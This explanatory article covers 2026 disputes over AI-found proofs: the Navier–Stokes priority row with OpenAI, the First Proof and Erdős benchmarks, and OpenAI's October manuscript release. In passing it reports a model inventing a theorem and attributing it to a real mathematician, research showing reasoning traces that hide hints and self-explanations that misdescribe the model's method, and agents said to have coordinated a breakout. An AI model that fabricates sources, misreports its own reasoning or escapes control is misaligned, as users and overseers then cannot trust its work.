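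A simpler sum shows how smoothness can disappear. Its nth layer is a wave of height 1/2ⁿ with 4ⁿ ripples per metre. The heights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so the total stays finite. But a wave's steepness is proportional to its height times its number of ripples per metre, which here is 2ⁿ. Each layer is twice as steep as the one before, and the sum has no definite slope anywhere.

Anyone who followed the Madrid strategy therefore needed a way to choose the layers so that the total force stayed smooth. Buckmaster and Alpöge found one for the Euler equations in August, after a year of mostly slow progress with Claude and Codex. Their solution was in their drafts but not in any published paper, so the dispute is largely about whether OpenAI's model overcame the same obstacle by itself.

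The order of events matters for what follows. These dates come from OpenAI and from Buckmaster, and the two sides don't dispute them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler result with a smooth force |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium problems have fallen, and starts its own attempt |
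| 3 September | Buckmaster emails OpenAI about the rumours |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | OpenAI completes the Lean version and speaks to Buckmaster |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results, with a statement by Buckmaster |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

### What OpenAI disclosed about the run

The official Navier–Stokes problem comes in four versions, and solving any one of them counts. Versions A and B require a proof that a fluid with no outside force always keeps moving smoothly, while C and D require a proof that some smooth force can make the motion break down. OpenAI gave the versions to separate groups of agents and gave other groups easier problems. One of these was the Euler question with no outside force, which nearly 100 agents settled in about 50 hours.

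That success persuaded OpenAI's staff to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, out of 4.9 million messages and 300 billion tokens for everything OpenAI attempted.

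Some press accounts report these figures imprecisely. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* describes 10,000 agents working for 88 hours straight, but many of them joined later. It also reports that, according to the company, a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. Willison got the same figure by pricing all 300 billion tokens at GPT-6 Astra's public rate of $50 per million. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens alone would cost $6.5 million. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, put the actual computing cost at several million dollars.

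This is more than most companies have said about how a model found a proof, but it is a summary and leaves out the details the dispute is about.

### What Buckmaster asked, and what OpenAI answered

In conversations with OpenAI on 6 September, Buckmaster asked when it had sent its first prompt. He says the company took some time to answer but eventually agreed that it had been in the past few days, after news of his work had reached OpenAI. Two days later, OpenAI publicly gave the date as 1 September.

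He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions or given it access to them. He says OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. When he asked again about training, he got no answer.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. Bubeck said, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI was less certain about training, writing that "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data derived from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

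The following evening OpenAI gave the New York Times a much stronger statement, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes. The company said that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex "over the last two months" had affected its model, through training or otherwise. Counting back from 9 September, that period starts in early July, so it includes the August breakthrough but leaves out most of the pair's year of work. The statement also doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts. Perhaps OpenAI stopped adding user data to this model's training before July, which would make both statements true, but the company gave no reason in the sentence it sent to the newspaper.

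Buckmaster wrote in his statement that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data, and that he was "not accusing anyone of anything". He went further the next day in a post that eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) reproduces, quoting the 28 August date and writing that OpenAI was admitting to having used training data from after his discovery. That doesn't follow from the date, because a company can start training a model in late August on text that it collected in the spring. He has also called for an independent investigation, which would be a better way to find out.

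The two sides also disagree about credit and how OpenAI behaved. OpenAI concedes priority on the forced Euler result but claims Navier–Stokes for itself. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked to have Alpöge left out as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations against him "false and inflammatory", but Gizmodo reports that he later apologised for the question, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

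Buckmaster and Alpöge have since released a proof that needs no outside force. It shows what they could do with AI, but it doesn't help show what OpenAI's model had learned from.

### Why the proof and its Lean version can't settle it

OpenAI's agents could have produced exactly the same proof and Lean file whether they worked out the whole argument from public papers or someone had pasted Buckmaster's drafts into the first prompt. Lean would have accepted the file in either case.

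Comparing the two teams' proofs looks more promising, but the people best placed to do it have described the resemblance differently. Sam Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", which Live Science says Buckmaster disputes. Bubeck said the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but Scientific American reported that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Alpöge began reading the proof on the evening it came out and wrote that, so far, it looked more like another Euler proof he and Buckmaster had than like the one they had published.

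Even a close resemblance would be weak evidence, because both teams had the same public starting point. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own 166-page paper places the construction in a line of work that includes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's. Good researchers who read the same papers may well take the same next step. A difference wouldn't clear OpenAI either, since a model could take one useful idea from a draft and use it in a proof that looks nothing like the original.

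A shared arbitrary choice would be stronger evidence that the proofs are connected. If both used the same strange constant where almost any number would work, coincidence would be hard to believe. Nobody has reported such a match here, but a model that rewrote the proof for publication could easily have removed it.

### Dated prompts and staff messages

Buckmaster first became suspicious because of the word "forced", which he called "a bright red flag" because he knew of almost nobody else who was trying to use an outside force. According to Scientific American, he alleged that OpenAI already had a team on the problem but turned to forcing once it knew about the pair's work.

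OpenAI's account suggests a more innocent explanation. Versions C and D of the official problem allow a force, so an agent given version C would have had that option from the start. That doesn't explain how the agents arrived at a method like the pair's, but they could have found the Madrid papers in their stored copy of the internet.

The dated prompts would show which account is closer to the truth. If versions C and D went out with the first agents on 1 September, forcing was part of the plan from the start. If they went out only on 3 or 4 September, Buckmaster's suspicion would look much more reasonable. The wording also matters, because a prompt that recommended building the flow in layers would have helped the agents far more than one that only stated the problem.

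But prompts don't show why OpenAI's staff put most of their effort into Navier–Stokes when they did. OpenAI says that the Euler result prompted the change of plan. If the Euler run started with the first agents, it ended on 3 or 4 September, about 38 hours before the Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster's email arrived on 3 September. The text he later published named neither the problem nor the method, though a mathematician who knew his field might have guessed that it was about fluids. An outsider can't tell whether the email influenced the decision.

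Knowing exactly what the rumours said would help trace the proof's ideas. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace the rumours and found that none of the people spreading them at OpenAI could point to a source outside the company. He later heard that in the original version, Claude had proved Navier–Stokes and another Millennium problem, the Hodge conjecture, "true". Anyone who believed that would have worked in the wrong direction, on versions A and B. But Kevin Bryan, who teaches strategy at the University of Toronto, wrote that OpenAI's AI had pursued a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work". He also called it unfair to suggest that OpenAI had trained on the pair's prompts. eChai Ventures reproduces both posts, but neither man had OpenAI's internal messages from 1 to 5 September, which would show what its staff had heard and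 when.

Documents would also be more reliable than anyone's memory of a hectic week. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that the model had been given only the problem statement. He says the team sent corrections while he was still on the call, and he learned that a group had worked on the problem, tried several things, and used Codex to write the prompt they had shown him. The people on the call were not necessarily lying, since they may not have known everything their colleagues had done. But the account changed within one afternoon, so Buckmaster understandably wouldn't settle for a verbal one.

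### Logs of what the agents read

A set of prompts would not show what the agents found for themselves, since the agents could run code and read the stored copy of the internet. They shouldn't have been able to find Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof in that copy, because it wasn't public until 7 September, two days after they had finished. The remaining worry is that the agents could open stored Codex sessions.

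An inspector could check this by looking at the system's permissions, which would show which files the agents were able to open. If those files didn't include user conversations, the inspector could rule out direct access without reading millions of messages. The inspector could also use software to search a log of the pages and files that the agents did open, looking for the pair's names or distinctive phrases from their drafts. The inspector would have to make sure that the log was complete, because a missing entry looks the same as a file that the agents never opened.

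The log would be useful even if OpenAI is right about user data. It would show whether the agents had read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, which ones, and how early in the run. Readers can currently see that the proof resembles the pair's work and that OpenAI's paper mentions it, but not how much the agents relied on it.

### Training data

Training is the hardest part to check, because a model may have learned from a text that it doesn't open during the run. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on what business customers type, but people with personal accounts have to opt out, according to Axios. Live Science couldn't establish which kind of account Buckmaster had used. He and Alpöge could clear up that much by publishing their account types and settings.

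If data from either account could be used for training, someone would have to search the training data for passages from the drafts. OpenAI de-identifies the data, which protects an author's privacy but not their priority, because the mathematics in a proof stays the same when the names are removed. The search would also have to go beyond exact matches, because OpenAI wrote of data "derived from" the pair's usage, which might include a model's summary of a session or a record of which answers a user had accepted. It would have to cover every version of the model that took part, since OpenAI switched its agents to a newer one during the run.

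A thorough search that found nothing would clear OpenAI of training on the drafts. Finding them wouldn't show whether they had mattered, because a model learns from an enormous amount of text and a few hundred pages might have changed it very little. The most direct test would be to train a second model without the drafts and give it the same task. That would be very expensive, and a single repeat wouldn't prove much, because agents can succeed or fail by luck.

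So it would be much easier to use the records to clear OpenAI than to prove wrongdoing. If the company is as sure as it told the New York Times it was, it has a good reason to let somebody examine them.

A month earlier, Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, had run into the same difficulty. One of Astra's ten August results was the first known non-sofic group. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, and a non-sofic group cannot be approximated by rearrangements of finitely many objects. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom and a colleague had spent months using ChatGPT to work on closely related mathematics. He was surprised that Astra had taken a route like his, because most researchers favoured another. He asked OpenAI whether his conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could reach them while it worked.

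According to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, the full reply from OpenAI researcher Mark Sellke was "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen". Thom later called this answer dishonest because he thinks it addressed only direct access. He had switched off training on 29 June, but he can't tell from that what happened to his earlier chats. His case is no more conclusive than Buckmaster's, since the method Astra built on was in a paper Thom had already published with Gábor Kun. Thom doesn't claim to have proof either, but he wants OpenAI to explain how it knows its answer is true.

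### Whether mathematicians should ask for this at all

The day after the announcement, Peter Woit (2026) argued in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians who use AI agents should describe in detail how they got their result, as experimental scientists describe their apparatus. For Navier–Stokes, he wanted OpenAI to document the agents, the training data, the prompts and their dates. His main reasons were that other mathematicians could then learn to use the methods and the community could settle questions of priority.

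Several readers objected in the comments. One said that mathematicians don't ask each other to make inspiration reproducible. A person may think about a problem for years and then have the idea while putting the bins out. Another, Michael Bussmann, asked why people should demand more of a language model than of other people. Woit replied that he wasn't asking for reproducibility. He thought mathematicians needed to know how the new tools had produced their results to decide how to deal with them.

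OpenAI could search its files for the source of an idea, if it has kept them, whereas nobody can search a person's memory for a half-forgotten conversation. Peter Shor described a researcher who had mentioned a problem and an approach to someone at another university and soon afterwards saw that person post a similar result, and very little could be done about it.

The same standard would apply to OpenAI's critics. Another commenter complained that Alpöge hadn't published the prompts or transcripts behind his own results with Claude, including the Jacobian counterexample. In the Navier–Stokes case, an inspector would need the pair's dated drafts to know which ideas to look for in OpenAI's records and when the pair had written them down.

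Because AGMAI's list omits training data, OpenAI could follow every item on it and still leave Buckmaster's second question open.

### Who could inspect the records without publishing them

OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. That was a substantial offer, and the prompts would probably have shown when forcing became part of the plan. But both men have a stake in the answer, Alpöge works for a competitor, and the offer didn't include training data.

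An inspector both sides agreed on would be a better choice. Buckmaster and Alpöge could hand over their drafts, and OpenAI its prompts, logs and training records, without either side seeing the other's files. The inspector would then publish answers to a few agreed questions: when the first prompt about a forced fluid went out, whether the agents could open user conversations, and whether any part of the drafts entered the training data. None of the answers would reveal a trade secret, give a rival any reasoning to train on, or expose other customers' conversations.

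Checking where a proof's ideas came from requires a mathematician who can recognise the same idea in different notation, and an engineer who knows where a company stores its data. AGMAI could supply the mathematician, and its members already expect to keep some things confidential. But OpenAI's part in the group's origins might make some people doubt its independence, and the group has no power to make a company open its files.

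A court can order an AI company to hand over users' conversations. Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's objection to an order to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the New York Times and its fellow plaintiffs, which OpenAI called a "dangerous precedent" for its users' privacy. A search for two people's drafts would be far narrower, and the people whose privacy was most at stake would be requesting it. A lawsuit would still be a slow and expensive way to find out who had an idea first.

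The records have to survive until someone checks them. Fifteen state attorneys general have already ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence about a different matter, in which its agents had coordinated a breakout, The Next Web reports. For the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI could voluntarily publish a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them, without releasing the files themselves. This would keep anyone from secretly editing the files later, though it wouldn't prove that they were complete or accurate to begin with.

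Mathematicians can use the same method to protect themselves. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had published a fingerprint of their Euler proof on 22 August, they could have kept the proof private and later shown exactly what they had on that date. The fingerprint would have secured their claim to the result, but it wouldn't have shown what happened to the drafts they had typed into Codex. Wu (2026) concludes in *“We Don’t Train on Your Data” Is a Promise* that the only assurance a researcher can fully check is that the data never left their own computer. For now, keeping it there means doing without the strongest models, which run on the companies' computers.

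## What outsiders can learn without the companies' records, and what those records would add

In 2026 mathematicians had many chances to see how much they could learn without the companies' records. Their tests worked well for models that anyone can use but didn't cover the companies' private ones. They learned a lot of mathematics from the proofs, but much less about how the models had searched for them.

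### Ten questions and a deadline

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research and invited people to have AI answer them. Most were lemmas, intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem. The eleven organisers had proved each one in about five pages or less, but had never put the proofs online. They kept the proofs encrypted until 13 February, about a week after publishing the questions, so that no model could look up the answers.

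Anyone could enter the challenge, with any model and any amount of human help. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but could not require them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both submitted answers to all ten questions. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs and six of DeepMind's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of DeepMind's. Together, the two companies at least partly solved as many as eight problems. The best public models had solved two in the organisers' own trials, and people who linked several models together solved only one more.

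Nobody outside the companies could explain the gap between eight and three. The companies might have had better models, better software around them, or mathematicians giving hints. DeepMind said there had been "absolutely no human intervention", but the organisers couldn't verify this. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model that was still in training and solved more of the problems as the days went by. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI didn't say which problems got which kind of help. It later added an appendix of prompts, but these were examples meant to "simulate" what its staff had typed.

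For the second round, the organisers ran every test themselves. They accepted only systems built on models that the public could use by 28 May (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They gave each system 24 hours and no human help, and required permission to publish its output and logs. *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* (Moskowitz) reports that they turned down offers to test internal models. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, said that a public service for mathematicians had to test models that mathematicians could use.

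Only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to these terms, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The academic groups entered harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and check their work. Tao was one of the senior researchers behind the UCLA entry. Thirty referees graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them, and a solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

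| System | Main model | Problems passed, out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Technical faults cost ProofCouncil one problem and disrupted the Momus run, so those two scores may be too low.

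The professor choosing thesis problems could learn a lot from these results. All four systems solved a question in combinatorial topology, but none made substantial progress on one in metric geometry. On the geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. ProofCouncil's attempt cost $951 and reached some of the ideas in the human proof, but missed the most original one. If she works in metric geometry, that omission suggests which step still needs a person.

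The scores apply only to a narrow range of problems. Each had a human proof of at most eight pages, and the organisers had checked beforehand that several public models couldn't solve it within half an hour. That made the set harder than a random selection of short lemmas, but it included no problems that had been open for decades.

By the third round, in October, the problems had become too easy to show the limits of the best systems. First Proof (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems for $36, and that ProofCouncil, now using Astra, solved nine. Between them, the systems solved all ten. An entry built on Kimi K3, which anyone can download, solved none.

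### How often models fail on Erdős problems

On 1 September, Epoch AI published a harder test that uses open problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, picked 68 of the 652 still open, choosing conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two. The other four, two older OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude models, settled none.

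Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with more money. It settled five of the 68 at least once. It disproved one of them in all six attempts, but proved two others in only one attempt out of three. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. If Astra has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time.

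Astra also failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures, about three attempts each. Three attempts are too few to show that it couldn't solve a particular conjecture. But if it had a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt, it would probably have solved about 40 of them, so its chance on most of them must have been much lower.

Adamczewski and Bloom also show why a success rate needs a careful definition. Google DeepMind's agent tried 353 Erdős problems, but these were formal statements, and some were parts or variants of the same problem. Its nine successes covered seven problems, and only four of those were unambiguously settled.

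The professor might still have concluded in September that the conjectures Astra couldn't solve were fairly safe. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results from an internal model, which settled many of the 68. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the problems, listed 17 as solved, 12 more than Astra had solved in the original tests. If the professor had chosen five at random from the 63 Astra hadn't solved, the chance that at least one would be solved within two months was about two in three.

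The number of problems in Epoch's test and the ones each model failed on are public, so Tao has the kind of information he wanted about those five models, but not about any model Epoch didn't have. First Proof has the same limitation because its organisers exclude internal models on principle. They have a good reason, but the exclusion leaves out the models most likely to solve a student's problem first.

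Epoch tested Astra before its release, so a company can let outsiders test an internal model without making it public. If OpenAI had run its newer model on the same 68 conjectures in September and published the result, mathematicians would have had some warning.

Bloom's list has another limitation for the professor, because Bloom chose the problems for their importance and most thesis problems are more ordinary. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on a random sample of conjectures that mathematicians have stated. This is a better way to estimate how models do on a typical question, although it too can only measure models that the testers can run.

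### What mathematicians learned from the unit distance disproof

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May is a good test of how much people can learn from a finished proof. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, nearly every point is one unit from four others. Each pair contains two points, so there are about 2n pairs.

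Shrinking the grid spacing gives more pairs. If the spacing is 1/5, two points are one unit apart when they are 5 steps apart in a straight line, or 3 steps one way and 4 the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Most points now have 12 partners, which makes about 6n pairs. With larger grids and better-chosen spacings, the number of partners keeps rising, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He expected the number of pairs, for large n, to be smaller than n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. OpenAI's model disproved this by finding arrangements with more pairs than n raised to some fixed power above 1. In OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Noga Alon said he found the answer surprising and that the construction applied fairly sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory.

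OpenAI published the proof with a companion paper by outside mathematicians. The company's abridged version of the model's chain of thought was a "rewritten summary", according to Smithsonian Magazine, and the company didn't release the model's original output.

That was enough for other people to make progress. Will Sawin of Princeton soon used the same approach to find an even better arrangement. He, Bloom and their colleagues then used similar techniques on the sum-product conjecture. Bloom had already thought about that problem quite a bit, and said that people try harder "once you know that something might be possible". OpenAI's result helped him partly by encouraging him, which the announcement alone could have done.

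Experts could also judge from the proof how original it was. Scientific American reported that the tools were not new, although using them on this problem apparently was. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI agreed that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who contributed to the companion paper, said that AI can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians". That may well explain the success, but the finished proof can't confirm it because it doesn't show how long the model searched or how many approaches it abandoned.

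Outsiders can learn something about the search by repeating it. *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that the mathematician Xiao Ma got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the disproof, which suggests that the problem didn't require OpenAI's internal model. But Ma was working after the announcement, when everyone knew the conjecture was false. If the prompt revealed that, ChatGPT had an easier task than the internal model. The article also points out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how often the company had rewritten its own prompt, or whether it had specialised the model for the task. A fair comparison would need both sets of prompts and both counts of failed attempts.

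Outsiders can sometimes identify a proof's sources from its text, without seeing the company's logs. In First Proof's second round, Richard Schwartz of Brown University set a variation on a theorem he had proved about paper Möbius bands. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof. Two of them reused his labels T, B, D and H without citing the paper, and the third cited it only as background to a different part of the argument.

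On another problem, two solutions resembled published work by the mathematician Turetsky but contained no such telltale details. The referees could only write that "if the AI system was aware of" that work, failing to cite it was a serious oversight. To find out whether the system was aware of it, they would have needed to know which texts it had processed.

### Can a model explain how it got there?

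Even a full reasoning trace may not fill these gaps, because a model can leave out something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Across six kinds of hint, when the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, someone who read only the trace would have thought that the model had reached the answer without the hint.

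This matters for credit. If an employee's prompt suggests a strategy for a proof, the model may use it without mentioning the suggestion. The trace would then make the strategy look like the model's own idea.

A trace of a difficult proof is probably more reliable than one of a multiple-choice answer, because a model can often pick an option without writing anything down but can't produce a long proof that way. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier experiments with harder tasks and found that models then had to write out the reasoning they were using. So the trace of a proof should contain most of the model's calculations and many of the dead ends. It is less likely to show why the model thought of an approach.

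An explanation that a model writes afterwards is even weaker evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described a correct method that it hadn't used, which was to add the 6 and the 9 and carry the 1, as children learn at school.

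A reasoning summary is no more reliable than the trace or explanation behind it. Readers can check whether an idea in the summary works, but the summary doesn't prove that the model had the idea without help.

Summaries are even less informative about a run like the one that solved Navier–Stokes, in which thousands of agents exchanged messages. An agent's trace may begin with an idea it received from another agent, so even an accurate trace would cover only part of the history. Someone with all the dated messages could search for the first appearance of a key idea and see which agents received it next. The dates come from the computer system, so that search doesn't depend on any model's explanation.

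### Records that don't rely on the model's explanation

Published prompts also let readers check whether a model was given hints. First Proof printed the entire prompt it used for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Apart from the question itself, the prompt contains instructions such as "Work very hard" and requests for careful citations, but no mathematics, so readers can see that the model had no hints. They couldn't check this with OpenAI's simulated prompts from the first round.

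Testers can also list a model's failures without an account of its reasoning. Adamczewski and Bloom reported which conjectures Astra had attempted and how often it had failed. They also disclosed that they had mistakenly measured Astra's spending at another model's lower prices, allowing it to spend nearly twice the intended $300. The official score therefore excludes a disproof that cost $405. Because they published the costs, readers can decide whether they agree with that exclusion.

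Astra's two official successes cost $218 and $247, but Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of each solution, including failed attempts, at roughly $10,000, about 40 times as much. They base this on $300 an attempt and a 3 per cent success rate. OpenAI disclosed the number of problems it had tried for its October release; *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the number as about 4,000. But OpenAI published prompts and summaries for only ten of the 372 problems on which it reported progress.

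Outsiders can also check some of these records later. Once a company releases a model, mathematicians can run the published prompts on a sample of the problems it solved and those it didn't. They would have to try each problem several times, since Astra sometimes succeeded only once in three attempts, and make sure the model couldn't look up the published answers. If the results differed greatly from the company's figures, mathematicians would have good reason to ask for the original logs.

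## What companies have published since the requests

On 6 October 2026, a week after AGMAI's recommendations came out, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes result. The manuscripts report full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI also said how many problems it had tried, about 4,000, which it hadn't done for Astra's ten results in August. But it published less about how the model found each proof than it had in August.

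### The October manuscripts

OpenAI published the files on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company sorted them into 372 groups. Several manuscripts often address the same problem. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups in theoretical computer science, 37 in combinatorics and 26 from other fields, which together contain 188 papers.

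One of the listed results is that five colours are not enough to paint every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians already knew that four colours are too few and seven are enough, so the model's result narrows the minimum to six or seven. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI presents 63 per cent of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and reports solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

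The most famous result is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the middle line, where it is 1/2. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the middle line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver of the strip.

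The result shows that the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8). There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and the new bound on the error is about 10³⁵, or one part in a thousand. The full hypothesis would reduce the bound to about 10²⁰.

OpenAI published a Lean proof of this theorem. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so a mathematician can quickly confirm that the computer checked the right claim. Someone outside the company has repeated the check.

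Many of the other manuscripts have no Lean proof. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report by The Verge, gives OpenAI's count as 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, which is about 42 per cent of the manuscripts, not of the 372 problems. OpenAI warned in the repository's introduction, quoted by Fortnow, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a single sign error, presumably because all three relied on the same step. Later counts therefore give 719 manuscripts. By 8 October, OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen others. Leech and colleagues consider that many repairs normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

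Other manuscripts depend on each other too. One concerns equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of this general kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The manuscript settles the same question for fractions in 62 pages, but it relies on new results from two other papers in the same release, so a specialist checking it has to check those papers too. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed either result as of 10 October.

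### Prompts, reasoning and cost

OpenAI's announcement mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning but no prompts, though Leech and colleagues found prompts for the same ten results in the repository. They object to OpenAI calling the summaries "reasoning traces", because the summaries are compressed accounts of what the model tried.

In August, OpenAI published a Lean proof and an account of the model's thinking for all ten of Astra's results. In October, it published prompts and summaries for fewer than 3 per cent of the problems. Writing and checking 372 summaries is more work than writing ten, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI left out most of the prompts. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so OpenAI would have had to copy out only one piece of text for each of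 those. It's also hard to see why those prompts would be trade secrets if ten similar ones weren't.

OpenAI chose the ten proofs, so they may not be typical. If the model found them with unusually little help, their prompts would understate how much help it received on the rest.

The summaries could still be quite informative, because these runs were short. OpenAI put the average computing effort per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, into 1 to 20 million tokens and a cost of $100 to $1,000. A 10,000-word summary would keep between one word in 75 and one in 1,500, compared with roughly one in ten million for Navier–Stokes.

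The October cost is in line with August's. In August, OpenAI's wording implied a total of about $2,000, or $200 per result, although Willison read it as up to $2,000 for each. Neither month's figure includes failures. If the problems that the model failed to solve took as much computing on average as the ones it solved, OpenAI paid for nearly 11 attempts per success, and the real cost was roughly $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 problems. That is still cheap, but the difference matters for estimating how soon a rival could do the same.

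The average is least useful for the zeta function result. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. A mathematician hoping to improve on 7/8 would want to know how much more computing it needed and whether people suggested the approach.

### The release against AGMAI's list

OpenAI promised on 6 October to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a non-profit that funds research in mathematics and science, announced initiatives to help mathematicians adapt to AI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic are together committing $15 million in money and resources, including $5 million from OpenAI.

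AGMAI had asked companies to fund this kind of work through existing non-profits, and the foundation is one. If OpenAI's share went entirely to its own October results, it would come to about $13,000 per problem. That could pay for a workshop on each of the most important problems, but not for a year of a specialist's time on each.

The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried the 4,000 problems while testing the model. The table compares the release, and the funding that followed, with AGMAI's main requests.

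| AGMAI's request | Result | What OpenAI did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on internal models | Not met | Said that it was important to continue | OpenAI |
| Name the model | Partly met | Identified it as the internal model behind Navier–Stokes | OpenAI |
| Publish the prompts | Partly met | Published them for ten results | Leech and colleagues |
| Publish at least a summary of the reasoning | Partly met | Published one for ten results | OpenAI |
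| Give the time and cost of each result | Partly met | Estimated computing in hours of ChatGPT Pro | OpenAI |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | Partly met | Gave the number tried, but no reasons for the choice in its announcement | The Express Tribune; OpenAI |
| Supply formal proofs as far as possible | Partly met | Supplied them for 300 of 719 manuscripts | Signal Desk |
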